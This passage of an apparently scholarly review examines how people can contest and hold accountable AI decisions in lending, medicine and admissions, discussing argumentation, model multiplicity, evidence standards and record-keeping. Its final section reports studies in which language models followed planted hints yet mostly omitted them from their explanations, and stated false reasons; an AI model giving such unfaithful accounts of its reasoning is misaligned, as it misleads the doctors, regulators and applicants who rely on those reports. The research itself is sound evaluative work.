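A patient who learns that the diagnosis drew on an old record can point out that the record is out of date. The entries on performance cover more than accuracy because, as Ploug and Holm note, complaining that a system sometimes makes mistakes does little to identify what it missed. A patient who knows that another condition was almost as probable can ask for a test to tell the two apart.

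The clinician's only duty in every case is to tell the patient that AI advice played a part. The rest of the list applies only if the patient contests the advice, though developers and hospitals must have the information ready and hospitals must train staff to explain it. Much of this information, such as the training data and the test results, is the same for every patient, so a hospital could prepare it once. Hospitals can also keep using complex models, because no one has to follow the model's calculations. The hardest item to provide is probably the list of inputs that mattered most. For an opaque model, this would have to come from a post hoc method such as SHAP, which may get it wrong.

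A clinician could trust the system and still say nearly all of this. The item about what the health professionals did is awkward because a doctor who accepted the output without thinking about it would have to admit that, and the patient might well object.

Ploug and Holm think that lending and the courts may need stronger requirements than medicine, because a doctor must act in the patient's interest while a bank also has its own interests. Even in medicine, their requirements are limited to information. A patient could receive all 13 items without anyone having to change the diagnosis.

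### Contesting by argument

In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) define a contestable system as one that can explain itself, exchange information with the person contesting a decision, and revise the decision when a challenge succeeds. The person contesting the decision must give grounds for the challenge.

One example is a lending model with three rules. It classes applicants as continuously employed if they have a job and have taken no career breaks, grants loans to those who are, and refuses everyone else. An applicant with a career break could object to the refusal or to the reasoning behind it, for instance by showing that their employer had encouraged the break for training. A bank manager or regulator could object to the rules in general. If the challenge succeeds, the bank can change the definition of continuous employment to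 allow for training or parental leave.

LIME or SHAP would be less useful to this applicant. Either could show that the career break counted against them, but not that the model had treated it as an interruption of employment, which is the step the applicant can dispute. Leofante and colleagues also complain that counterfactual explanations offered as recourse are "one-shot" and don't allow follow-up questions.

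They propose building contestable systems with computational argumentation. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a program drawing inferences from a graph whose nodes are arguments and whose edges show which arguments attack or support others. In a simple version, the program accepts an argument unless it also accepts one of that argument's attackers. If the bank lends whenever argument A fails, the dispute about the career break might then develop as follows.

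| Argument added | What it attacks | Decision once it is added |
|---|---|---|
| **A.** The applicant was not continuously employed, so the bank should refuse the loan. | – | Refuse |
| **B.** The break was training arranged by the employer, so it did not interrupt employment. | A | Lend |
| **C.** Nothing in the file shows that the employer arranged it. | B | Refuse |
| **D.** A letter from the employer confirms that it did. | C | Lend |

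Argument C defeats B, which restores A, the reason for refusing. The letter then defeats C, so B is restored and A no longer holds. At each step, the applicant can see which argument they need to answer.

More elaborate systems give each argument a numerical strength. Kampik and colleagues show how to find changes to the initial strengths that would put the arguments in a desired final order. Other researchers have combined argumentation with large language models, at first in systems that let users correct the reasoning behind a single yes-or-no answer. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) presents a method that goes beyond yes-or-no decisions and lets people contest the model as a whole as well as its individual outputs. The paper includes an experiment on recommending treatments for a type of brain tumour.

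Leofante and colleagues claim that argumentation is uniquely suited to contestable AI, but their position paper leaves much of the evidence to future work. Their lending model consists of readable rules, so changing a rule changes how the bank decides. With a neural network, someone would first have to represent the model as a graph of arguments. If the graph were inaccurate, an applicant might defeat an argument that had played no part in the decision. Correcting the network itself might mean retraining it. People would still have to judge whether the employer's letter was genuine and whether training ought to count as employment.

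### What people facing a decision want

Most work on contestability is theoretical. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who might have to contest a decision themselves. The 21 participants had rented out their homes for short stays, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. The researchers chose equal numbers with low, medium and high knowledge of AI. Each participant read a fictional letter in which their city accused them of an illegal holiday let and mentioned a penalty of up to €21,750. They then saw an information sheet about the AI system, which Amsterdam had designed but not deployed as of January 2024. The sheet included a SHAP-style list of factors that had raised the risk score, such as the street code (+3.87) and whether the report was anonymous (+2.5).

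All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and the list did not tell them. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," said one. They wanted evidence and a clear reason, so they could work out whether they had broken a rule, had a licence that the city had overlooked, or had never let the home. Many also wanted to see the policy behind the decision. The list would probably meet Ploug and Holm's requirement to name the most important inputs, which suggests that a system can meet it and still leave people without grounds for a challenge.

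Participants who knew little about AI were mostly uninterested in how the system worked, because they didn't see how they would use the information. Those who wanted details of the model tended to have experience with fairness in AI. Participants generally preferred a human reviewer, ideally one who would listen to them, and many also wanted help from an independent third party. They thought it would be more feasible to challenge the system itself as a group, since people with similar cases could look for repeated errors.

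The participants were highly educated and were responding to an imaginary accusation. A few said they would not have read the information sheet outside the interview, although some raised concerns about the system only after reading it. Less educated people may need even more help to contest a decision.

### Human review only on appeal

In *How AI can learn from the law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) propose that AI make routine initial decisions without human involvement. A human expert would review a case only if someone affected by the decision appealed.

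This would save expert time. Cohen and colleagues also argue that people who take part in every decision often make the results worse, because they are less consistent than algorithms and may act on biased information. An appeal can bring in facts that the model lacks. For example, a model that ranks patients for kidney transplants may rightly consider the distance between donor and recipient, but a reviewer might make an exception for a patient in Hawaii because it is so far from the mainland United States. Reviewers can also weigh moral considerations, and patients may feel more in control if they can appeal.

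The proposal borrows some rules from the courts. Reviewers would defer to the AI on questions of pure accuracy, such as whether a spot on an X-ray needs attention, unless it had made a clear error. They would consider questions of fairness afresh. They could also examine many appeals together, which could reveal a bias that might not be visible in any one case. Cohen and colleagues mention a US healthcare algorithm that used patients' past costs as a measure of their needs, and therefore recommended too little help for Black patients, whose care had tended to cost less.

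For routine decisions, this arrangement removes the conflict between trust and scrutiny by removing the decision-maker who was supposed to have both attitudes. The AI is then no longer a decision-support tool. With no officer to notice an odd score, the organisation would have to rely on testing and appeals to find out when the model was wrong. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence comparing such a system with other ways of involving people. A bank could also compromise by keeping its officers, letting them trust the scores, and setting up a separate team for appeals.

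### Errors that nobody challenges

An appeals process corrects errors only if people use it. Ploug and Holm expect that most patients will not want to contest the AI's advice, and Cohen and colleagues warn that the people who appeal may mostly be sophisticated or well-off. They suggest free "appeal assistants", similar to public defenders, and perhaps a financial reward for winning. They also consider fees and penalties for frivolous appeals, but these could put off the people the assistants are meant to help.

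Appeals can be useful even when few people make them. A single good challenge can expose a fault that affects thousands of people, if the organisation then checks other cases for it. However, this works best for faults that affect people who are likely to complain, so a bank cannot take an applicant's silence as evidence that it was right to refuse them.

Contestability also burdens the person harmed by the error. Huang and Grote say that decision-subjects have to detect errors in decisions about themselves, while developers and the organisations using a model have to show that it is reliable overall. The applicant may have to find the error using information the bank has selected to suit itself. The people in the holiday-rental interviews agreed that correcting the AI's mistakes was not their responsibility, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take.

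One reply is to shift the burden of proof. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the organisation operating the AI should have to show that a contested decision was fair. Huang and Grote's low threshold for starting a review would also help, as would their suggestion to let people test a limited number of their own "what if" questions on the model. These measures make contesting easier, but the applicant still has to suspect a mistake and find the time to pursue it. One interviewee proposed that the city's employees should contest the AI's findings before sending any letters. This would protect innocent people much better, but the employees would have to question every finding, which would bring back the conflict with trust.

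Finally, people rarely challenge errors in their own favour, and Huang and Grote's definition covers only unfavourable decisions. An applicant who receives a loan because of an inflated score is unlikely to complain, even if they can't afford the repayments, and a patient who wrongly gets the all-clear has no reason to object until symptoms appear. When the AI allocates something scarce, such as kidneys, an error in one patient's favour means someone else goes without.

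Other people could contest some of these decisions. Cohen and colleagues would allow appeals from relatives, doctors, insurers and anyone else affected, and Leofante and colleagues mention regulators. But a patient who misses out on a kidney may have no way of knowing that an error moved someone else up the list. Relying on appeals could also distort the model. If developers correct it mainly in response to successful appeals, they will hear about decisions that were too harsh but almost never about those that were too lenient. To find the lenient errors, the organisation would have to check a sample of decisions that nobody contested.

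## What evidence is enough to overturn a decision

An applicant who suspects a mistake and appeals can still lose because the evidence is too weak. Freiesleben and colleagues ask which kinds of evidence should be enough to overturn a decision, and they judge this by the decision-maker's own standards. If a bank says it lends to people who are likely to repay, it should reverse a refusal once it learns that the applicant is likely to repay. Few disputes over algorithmic decisions are likely to reach a court, so the two sides mostly have to negotiate. Relying on the bank's own standards helps the applicant because they don't first have to persuade the bank to adopt better ones.

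### Three senses of a correct decision

Let 1 stand for lending and 0 for refusing. A decision about applicant i is *normatively correct* if it matches the fact the bank cares about, which is whether the applicant would repay. If yᵢ is 1 for someone who would repay and 0 for someone who wouldn't, the normatively correct decision is

d*(i) = yᵢ

The bank doesn't know yᵢ when it decides, and it never finds out about the people it refuses. It has to work from features such as income and debts, and it accepts some risk of error by choosing a threshold τ. Let p(x) be the true probability that a person with features x repays. The *epistemically correct* decision is

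d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

For the bank in the running example τ is 0.7. (That bank also lends at exactly 70, but nothing below depends on this.) The bank doesn't know p either. It has a model p̂ that estimates p, and a file x̃ that may contain errors. Its *actual decision* is

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

A decision can be epistemically wrong but normatively correct. Suppose the model scores our applicant at 58, but 75% of people with the applicant's true features repay. The refusal is then epistemically wrong, but it is normatively correct if this applicant is among the 25% who default. Conversely, a refusal would be epistemically correct but normatively wrong for someone whose whole file counts against repayment but who then wins the lottery and pays the loan back.

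Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels at which something may be wrong, with the strongest grounds for reversal at the top.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Normative contestability** | The decision does not match what the applicant would in fact do | New evidence that overrules the features used |
| **Epistemic contestability** | The decision does not match what the applicant's true features warrant | Disagreement among equally good models, or a corrected record |
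| **Somewhere contestability** | The model decides wrongly in at least one case close to the applicant's | A counterfactual or Anchors explanation that clashes with a sound intuition |
| **Somewhere inaccuracy** | The model's score is wrong in at least one case close to the applicant's | A LIME explanation that clashes with a sound intuition |

Only the top two levels concern the applicant's own decision. If the file is accurate, an epistemic error implies an error at both lower levels, because the applicant's own case counts as close to itself. An error at a lower level implies nothing about the levels above.

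### Why a strange explanation is weak evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on a German dataset of 1,000 borrowers. The tree rejected one applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344. According to the counterfactual explanation, the tree would have approved a request for 1,382. In the LIME explanation, too, asking for more money improved this applicant's chances.

Such a model is clearly flawed. It was right about 68% of the test cases, slightly fewer than if it had approved everyone. But the flaw may not be enough reason for the bank to reverse the refusal. Many writers on explainable AI have hoped that explanations would help applicants contest decisions by letting them compare the explanation with a rule of thumb and object when the two clash.

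The rule of thumb may be mistaken. A lender can have good reason to refuse a 17-year-old and accept an 18-year-old, even though people expect very similar applicants to get the same decision. An exceptionally high income may count against an applicant because it sometimes goes with irregular self-employment, even though people expect a higher income never to hurt. But Freiesleben and colleagues mainly argue that the inference fails even if the rule of thumb is sound.

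A counterfactual might show that the model refuses a loan applicant but accepts a nearly identical person. If both deserve the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them, but its mistake could be accepting the other person, in which case neither should get the loan.

A small example from their appendix shows how this happens. Each applicant has a single feature x between 0 and 1, and the true probability of repaying is x itself. The threshold is 0.5. The model estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise.

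| | Applicant | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature x** | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| **Model's estimate** | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| **Actual decision** | Refuse | Lend |
| **True probability** | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| **Epistemically correct decision** | Refuse | Refuse |

The applicant is right that the two cases deserve the same treatment, and right that the model has made a mistake. But the mistake was to approve the neighbour. (The appendix puts the neighbour at 0.25, where the model's estimate is exactly 0.5 and it still refuses, so the example needs a slightly higher value.)

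A conflict with a LIME explanation is even weaker evidence for overturning a decision. At x = 0.6 in the same example, LIME's slope is negative, which implies that raising x lowers the score, although the true probability rises with x. The scores around that point are therefore wrong, but the model's decision to lend to everyone near 0.6 is still right. Even the conclusion that the scores are wrong requires LIME's straight line to fit the model closely, since otherwise the negative slope might be LIME's own error.

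Anchors, a later method from the inventors of LIME, looks for a few conditions that nearly guarantee the model's decision for nearby cases, whatever their other features. Suppose a model refuses 98% of nearby applicants who want a loan for more than 31 months and have a certain kind of current account, but everyone with large savings should get a loan. If more than 2% of all nearby cases meet those two conditions and also have large savings, the model must be wrongly refusing at least one of them, though not necessarily the applicant whose refusal is being explained.

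There is an exception if the applicant has large savings and large savings really are sufficient grounds for a loan. The refusal is then wrong, but the rule alone proves this, and the anchor adds nothing. Few lending rules are that dependable, since heavy debts can outweigh almost any advantage. Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample avoids this exception by using an applicant to whom the sound rule doesn't apply.

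Most models are wrong somewhere, so a strange explanation is a good reason for the bank to examine its model, and perhaps for the applicant to keep looking. But it doesn't show that the applicant should have received the loan.

### Disagreement among equally good models

Some of the choices developers make when they build a model are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the training. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that this needn't mean the developer did anything wrong. Any model that makes errors could have made them about different people.

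All the loan figures in the rest of this section are invented. Suppose the bank repeats the process that produced its model until it has 100 equally good models, and runs our applicant's file through each. Of these, 38 approve the loan and 62 refuse it. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a model drawn at random from this process then has a probability of at least 0.38 of deciding wrongly about this applicant. The proof takes two lines:

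- If lending is correct, the 62 models that refuse are wrong.
- If refusing is correct, the 38 models that approve are wrong.

At least 38 of the 100 are wrong either way. In general,

P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ min{P(d̂ = 1), P(d̂ = 0)}

where the probabilities range over the models that the process might have produced.

The 38% bound describes the bank's procedure for choosing a model, before anyone knows which model it will choose. It is not the probability that this refusal was a mistake. If refusing is correct, all 62 refusing models are right, including the bank's, and the 38 errors belong to models the bank never used. To work out how likely this refusal is to be wrong, someone would also need to know how likely it was that lending was correct, which can't be determined by counting the models.

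A unanimous vote also does not prove that a decision is correct. If all 100 models refuse, the bound falls to zero, but models trained on the same faulty data can all be wrong.

The result also assumes that the applicant's file is accurate and that the bank's model is itself a random draw from the process. The bank could reply that it had good reason to prefer its model. That would be a fair answer if the model had proved more accurate on new applicants, but not if the bank chose it for being cheaper or easier to read, since neither makes its decision on this applicant more likely to be right. The figure of 0.38 is also only an estimate. With 100 models, its standard error is about 0.05, and small sets of models tend to underestimate the true bound.

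Models can disagree for different reasons. If they all score the applicant between 66 and 74, the applicant really is borderline. If their scores range from 30 to 95, that suggests the data contain little information about people like this one. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites findings that predictions vary most near the threshold and that the variation disproportionately affects people from minority groups. However, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), many good models can exist and still mostly agree about individuals, so disagreement may be far milder than worst-case calculations suggest.

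Freiesleben and colleagues think that such disagreement can make a decision indefensible, but they name no figure at which a bank must reverse a refusal. The recidivism study mentions a possible policy of resolving ambiguity in the subject's favour. This suits lending less well than criminal justice, where courts already give defendants the benefit of the doubt. Borrowers who can't repay are worse off for having had the loan, and a bank that lent whenever 38% of its models approved would in effect have lowered its threshold. It seems right to conclude only that the bank can no longer defend the refusal just by pointing to the score, and needs some other ground for it.

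When a person makes the final decision, disagreement among models matters only if the score influences that person. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this at a selective US university. They built two similarly accurate models that placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. Seeing the more favourable score didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two models disagreed substantially.

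An unlucky draw of the model therefore did little harm there. But that university used no cut-off, and its officers also read essays and recommendation letters. A bank that normally refuses everyone below 70 ties its decisions much more closely to the score. Its applicants need to know both the other models' results and how much the score counted.

The bank could also cheat by picking 100 models that agree with its own. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend drawing the models at random and assembling them without regard to the applicant's details.

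### A mistake in the record

Suppose our applicant's file lists the same £6,000 car loan twice. Without the duplicate, the bank's own model gives a score of 72, and the applicant qualifies.

Correcting an error in the applicant's file is the simplest way to overturn a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues' proof assumes that the model decides correctly when it has the right information. A bank can hardly dispute this assumption without questioning the model it uses for everyone else. However, the correction must raise the score enough to reach the threshold. If removing the duplicate entry raised the score only to 66, which is still too low, the bank would have to correct the file but could still refuse the loan.

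To overturn a decision, the applicant has to see the file, prove what is wrong with it and have the model run again. Nobody has to understand why the model gives debts the weight it does. Applicants need to see the file because they usually know only the details they entered themselves, and the bank may have added a court judgment against someone else with the same name. Freiesleben and colleagues, like Huang and Grote, would let applicants test a limited number of alternative inputs, and would also show applicants the information used about them. To succeed, the applicant has to test values they can prove are true, unlike the £45,000 income in the counterfactual explanation. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) adds that the organisation must have recorded an input or a rule before anyone can contest it.

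An appeal based on a corrected record assumes that the model is reliable, whereas the argument from multiplicity casts doubt on the model's reliability. An applicant can still use both as alternatives, arguing that the corrected score of 72 is a pass if the model is reliable, and that the original score of 58 was a poor reason to refuse if it isn't.

### Evidence that the model never considered

Now suppose the file is accurate, but the applicant has a letter from their employer confirming a promotion next month, with a salary of £45,000. The model has no field for future income. Of all the people whose files match this applicant's, 58% repay, but the rate is 80% among those who also have such a letter.

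Freiesleben and colleagues call this *overruling evidence*. The refusal was correct given the features X that the model used, and it stops being correct once the bank takes the additional evidence E into account. Formally, E overrules the decision if

d_X(x) ≠ d_{X,E}(x, e)

where d_X = 1 if P(Y = 1 | X) > τ, and d_{X,E} = 1 if P(Y = 1 | X, E) > τ. Their printed definition contains a misprint, because it makes both decisions depend on X and E together. The two decisions would then always be identical, and no evidence could ever overrule anything.

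The case for considering such evidence rests on the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap discussed in 1947. The principle is that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. Freiesleben and colleagues support it with a theorem that using E never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions if the bank knows the true probabilities both with and without E.

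The theorem is false in its stated form, which covers every threshold τ. The proof assumes that comparing the true probability with τ always gives the fewest errors, but this holds in general only when τ is 0.5. At other thresholds, the bank deliberately accepts more errors of one kind to avoid errors of another.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and 200 applicants each have a 0.85 probability of repaying. The bank lends to all of them, and on average 30 default, so 15% of its decisions are wrong. New evidence then divides the applicants into two equal groups.

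| | Number | Decision | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before:** everyone at 0.85 | 200 | Lend | 30 |
| **After:** half at 0.95 | 100 | Lend | 5 |
| **After:** half at 0.75 | 100 | Refuse | 75 |

The bank knows more than it did, and now gets 80 decisions wrong, or 40%.

The bank has still made better decisions by its own standards. A threshold of 0.8 makes sense for a bank that considers a bad loan four times as costly as a wrongly refused one. If a wrong refusal costs 1 and a bad loan costs 4, the total cost falls from 120 to 95. We can repair the theorem by counting these costs instead of errors, but that doesn't help the 75 people who would have repaid and now can't borrow.

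All the extra errors in the example come from turning approvals into refusals, so it is not an argument against accepting new evidence in general. An appeal by a refused applicant can only turn a refusal into an approval. If the threshold is at least 0.5, evidence that justifies this change must put the probability of repayment above one half, which makes lending more likely to be right than refusing. A bank that hears appeals only from people it has refused can therefore expect fewer wrong decisions, provided it judges the evidence well.

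That proviso matters because the bank has no model that includes promotion letters, let alone every other document an applicant might bring, so nobody can look up the 80% figure. Applicants have to argue that their evidence changes the probability enough, and they submit only what helps them. Freiesleben and colleagues expect negotiation, and think the bank should be most willing to listen when its model performs poorly or the case is very uncertain.

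The person who weighs the evidence may also be biased. Lee and colleagues describe a bail reform in Kentucky that gave judges a recommended default based on risk scores. Judges overrode it in favour of harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. But discretion helped in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened child welfare calls used their own judgement alongside an algorithm. The rates at which they flagged Black and white children for investigation differed by 9%, compared with 20% for the algorithm alone.

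Even good evidence seldom proves that a loan refusal was normatively wrong, because proof would require knowing that the applicant will repay. A student accused of cheating can more easily disprove the accusation, because it concerns something in the past, and saved drafts of the essay may show whether the student cheated.

### Contesting the standards themselves

All this takes the bank's aims and threshold as given. A model might give women lower scores because women repaid less often in its training data. Its refusals could be epistemically correct and still be discriminatory. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds, but deliberately leave those grounds to other work.

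In *A framework to contest and justify algorithmic decisions* (2021), Henin and Le Métayer start with norms instead. As Freiesleben and colleagues describe it, people contest a decision by appealing to norms and justifications, and an interactive tool called Algocate generates evidence for and against the decision. For example, if a norm prohibited the bank from counting parental leave as a break in employment, an applicant refused because of parental leave could appeal to that norm without having to show anything about the probability of repayment.

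Freiesleben and colleagues find the idea sound but hard to put into practice, because someone has to write out all the norms in logical form and rank the strength of the arguments. A bank would have to settle in advance whether, for example, a steady job outweighs two missed payments. The objection is fair, but their own framework depends on the true probability p, which nobody has. It also requires a fact that the decision is supposed to match. Such a fact exists in lending and in accusations of cheating, but not in college admissions. Lee and colleagues note that admissions officers weigh several aims that have no common measure, and that no answer is objectively correct. An unsuccessful candidate can hardly claim that the decision misjudged the facts, so an appeal to the university's norms may be the only kind open to them.

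Henin and Le Métayer also hold that justifications differ in kind from explanations. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) develop this distinction in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, where an explanation describes how a decision came about and a justification gives reasons that make it acceptable. Muralidharan and Savulescu likewise argue that being able to contest a decision depends less on seeing inside the algorithm than on understanding why the decision is correct.

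### Whether contesting needs an explanation

To use the three stronger kinds of evidence, our applicant needs the results from the other models, a copy of the file, the chance to have the corrected file scored again, and somewhere to send the employer's letter. None of this reveals how the model works or why it produced 58, so a bank could provide all of it for a model that no one understands. A contestable system may therefore need no explanation in the standard sense.

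Moreira and colleagues take the opposite view, writing that "without explainability, contestation becomes arbitrary". So part of their formal definition requires every decision to come with an explanation that each affected person can act on. Yet their condition for a successful challenge includes only the challenge, the decision and the system, not the explanation. They also accept that decisions can be partly contestable without a full explanation, for example through audits that look for patterns in outcomes.

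Explanations do help people find evidence. A SHAP list that shows −14 for debts gives the applicant a reason to check the debts first, where they may find the duplicate car loan. The duplicate entry is then the evidence that persuades the bank, and the applicant could have found it without the list by reading the whole file.

Discrimination is harder to expose without something like an explanation, because the applicant has to know what affected the score. An applicant could detect some discrimination by changing only the entry for sex and seeing whether the score changed, but this test wouldn't reveal a model that used another feature as a stand-in for sex. So the conclusion holds best for decisions that are wrong by the bank's own standards, which are the errors Freiesleben and colleagues meant to cover.

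### What the officer must do with the evidence

A corrected record requires the least of the loan officer, who checks the documents, runs the model again and follows the new score. The officer doubts only the file, so they can keep trusting the model without question. The correction settles the matter only if they do.

When 38 of 100 models disagree with the bank's, the officer has to stop treating the score as settled for this applicant. More explanations won't show which models are right, so the officer needs to look for information from outside the models or pass the case to someone with the authority to decide it on other grounds. Frohnapfel and colleagues would tell organisations about such disagreements from the start, so that they could bring in human oversight before anyone complained. An officer could then keep trusting any score that came without a warning, but would have no protection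 against errors that all the models share.

The employer's letter is the most demanding case. Even if the officer accepts that 58% is exactly right for people with this file, they still have to judge how much the letter changes it, and the model can't help with that. An officer who has followed the scores for years may have had little practice making such judgements, and one whose manager questions every loan below 70 may be reluctant to act on them. For the letter to make any difference, the bank has to give the officer permission to lend despite the score and time to write down why.

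## Explainability as being able to answer for a decision

Under another proposed redefinition, a system is explainable if the people responsible for it can truthfully explain to others how a decision was made. A written reason for refusing a loan can still be useful a year later, when an auditor or regulator may ask how the bank reached its decision, even if the applicant never complained. The loan officer doesn't have to understand the model while using it, as long as someone can later establish what happened and answer for it.

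People contest a decision to get it corrected, but holding someone to account also means judging how they behaved. An officer who refuses a loan by tossing a coin has behaved badly even if the applicant would have defaulted. Reviewers can also choose which cases to examine, including loans that the bank should not have granted.

### What accountability consists of

"Accountability" often means little more than good government. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, gives it a narrower meaning. It is a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, but the parts of his definition also fit a bank or a hospital. Here are two imagined cases:

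| | A bank's model counted a car loan twice | A doctor followed a prescribing tool and harmed a patient |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor** | The bank, or the loan officer | The hospital, or the doctor |
| **Forum** | A financial regulator | A disciplinary tribunal |
| **Account** | What was in the file, how the model scored it, and why the officer followed the score | What the tool recommended, and why the doctor prescribed it |
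| **Questions** | Why did nobody notice the duplicate? | Did the doctor check the patient's kidney function? |
| **Judgement** | The bank's checks were inadequate | The doctor fell short of professional standards |
| **Consequences** | A fine, or an order to review similar refusals | A warning or suspension |

A bank that publishes its model's test results is being transparent, but Bovens would not call it accountable until a specific forum can question it about those results. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. For example, many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone and rely on parliament or publicity to put pressure on the organisation.

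The account has to be true as well as persuasive. If the officer thinks of a good reason for the refusal only after the regulator calls, that reason might justify the refusal, but it doesn't explain how the refusal came about.

### Explanations for courts and for the people affected

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) examines when US law requires people to explain their decisions. It concludes that society generally expects an explanation when the decision affected someone else, there is some reason to suspect an error, and someone could act on knowing about the error. Explanations take time, so people don't demand them for every decision. For example, new doctors explain their diagnoses to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors usually don't have to.

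A legally useful explanation, in their view, answers at least one of these questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

The bank can often answer these questions by changing the inputs and rerunning the model, without revealing the model's inner workings. Courts likewise don't require people to describe the brain activity behind their decisions. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend holding AI systems to roughly the standard that the law already sets for people, so that nobody can avoid explaining a decision by handing it to a machine.

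US credit law can set a strict standard for a true account of a decision. As *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes, a lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons. Under the official interpretation, these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and include every principal reason. The regulator confirmed in 2022 that this applies to complex algorithms too. Our bank could therefore cite the applicant's debts and income. It could not cite a short employment history, even if that sounded reasonable, because the applicant's eight years with one employer had raised the score.

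The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh gives a moral basis for such duties in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019). He begins with Aristotle's view that people are responsible for an action only if they control it and know what they are doing. A judge who lengthens a sentence because of a risk score, without knowing how the score was produced, doesn't fully know what she is doing. Coeckelbergh adds that the prisoner can demand reasons from her. The judge owes the answer, and anything the software displays is only there to help her give it. She needs to know enough about the software to pick out what matters to the person asking, but she doesn't need to know everything, because people who ask "why?" rarely want a complete causal history.

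### What the bank has to record

A doctor can usually say something about an old diagnosis, although people's memories of their own reasons are often inaccurate. As Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out, AI systems don't automatically store information about their decisions, so someone has to plan for this when designing the system. To reconstruct our applicant's refusal a year later, the bank would need:

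- the file exactly as the model received it
- the version of the model and the lending threshold in use that day
- the score and any explanation that the officer saw
- what the officer did with them, and the reason the officer gave at the time.

Suppose the bank had since removed the duplicate car loan from the file and kept no copy of the original. Running the model again would give 72, and nobody could tell why the officer had seen 58.

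The record also has to cover more than the model. Coeckelbergh notes that a harmful outcome can involve many people and pieces of technology, such as a faulty sensor that feeds an aeroplane's software. The duplicate loan might have come from a credit agency, so the bank needs to know who supplied each entry and when.

Even a full record may not answer a question that nobody anticipated. If the bank never recorded applicants' ages, it cannot check whether the model used some other feature as a stand-in for age. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore want organisations to collect such sensitive details for testing but hide them from decision-makers. Storing these details creates a privacy risk and costs money. But courts sometimes draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep proper records, so deleting records is also risky.

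Stored inputs also make it possible to test an explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues treat an explanation as a simple rule that makes predictions. The explanation is faithful around an applicant if its prediction matches the model's and the two still agree after small changes to the applicant's file. A regulator could then require explanations to pass this test in a certain share of cases, and could identify those that fail.

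### Whether a language model's stated reasons are the real ones

Large language models can give a recommendation with a fluent paragraph of reasons that looks like the account a regulator wants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects how a model reached its output, from plausibility, meaning how convincing people find it. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers use indirect tests of faithfulness, which don't always agree.

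One way to test an explanation is to plant a misleading hint and see whether the explanation mentions it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues gave 100 medical exam questions to three leading models of 2025, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without hints, the models answered 86–92% correctly. When the researchers added a line stating that a wrong answer was correct, the models chose it 74–85% of the time. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude's mentioned it in about half of these cases. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, disclosed a hint they had used in only 1–20% of cases. A doctor who repeated such an explanation could easily leave out what produced the answer.

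Another test removes a stated reason from the question to see whether the answer changes. In Afolabi and colleagues' experiment, the answer changed for only about 10% of the reasoning steps. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, using 150 questions and six models, most of them open-weight. Removing a medical concept that the model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time.

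These low figures don't show that the models invented the other reasons. If a patient has three signs of a disease and any two are enough for the diagnosis, removing one doesn't change the diagnosis. Bolla and colleagues also found that cited concepts mattered less often when the model's answer was correct (21% of concepts, against 40% for incorrect answers) and when the question was easy. They suspect that the models were using shortcuts, but easy questions may contain more evidence than a model needs. The hint experiments are more troubling because the researchers know what changed the answer and can see that the explanation omits it.

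Some stated reasons are false in ways anyone can check. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose between short profiles, mostly of films, and name something missing from a profile they rejected. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile contained the fact the model said was missing. A bank's reviewer could catch the same mistake by comparing the stated reason with the file.

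A model's stated reasons still contain some information about how it tends to decide. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), reading a model's explanation helped other models predict how it would answer related questions, and for the best models this corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. This evidence does not show why a model refused a particular applicant.

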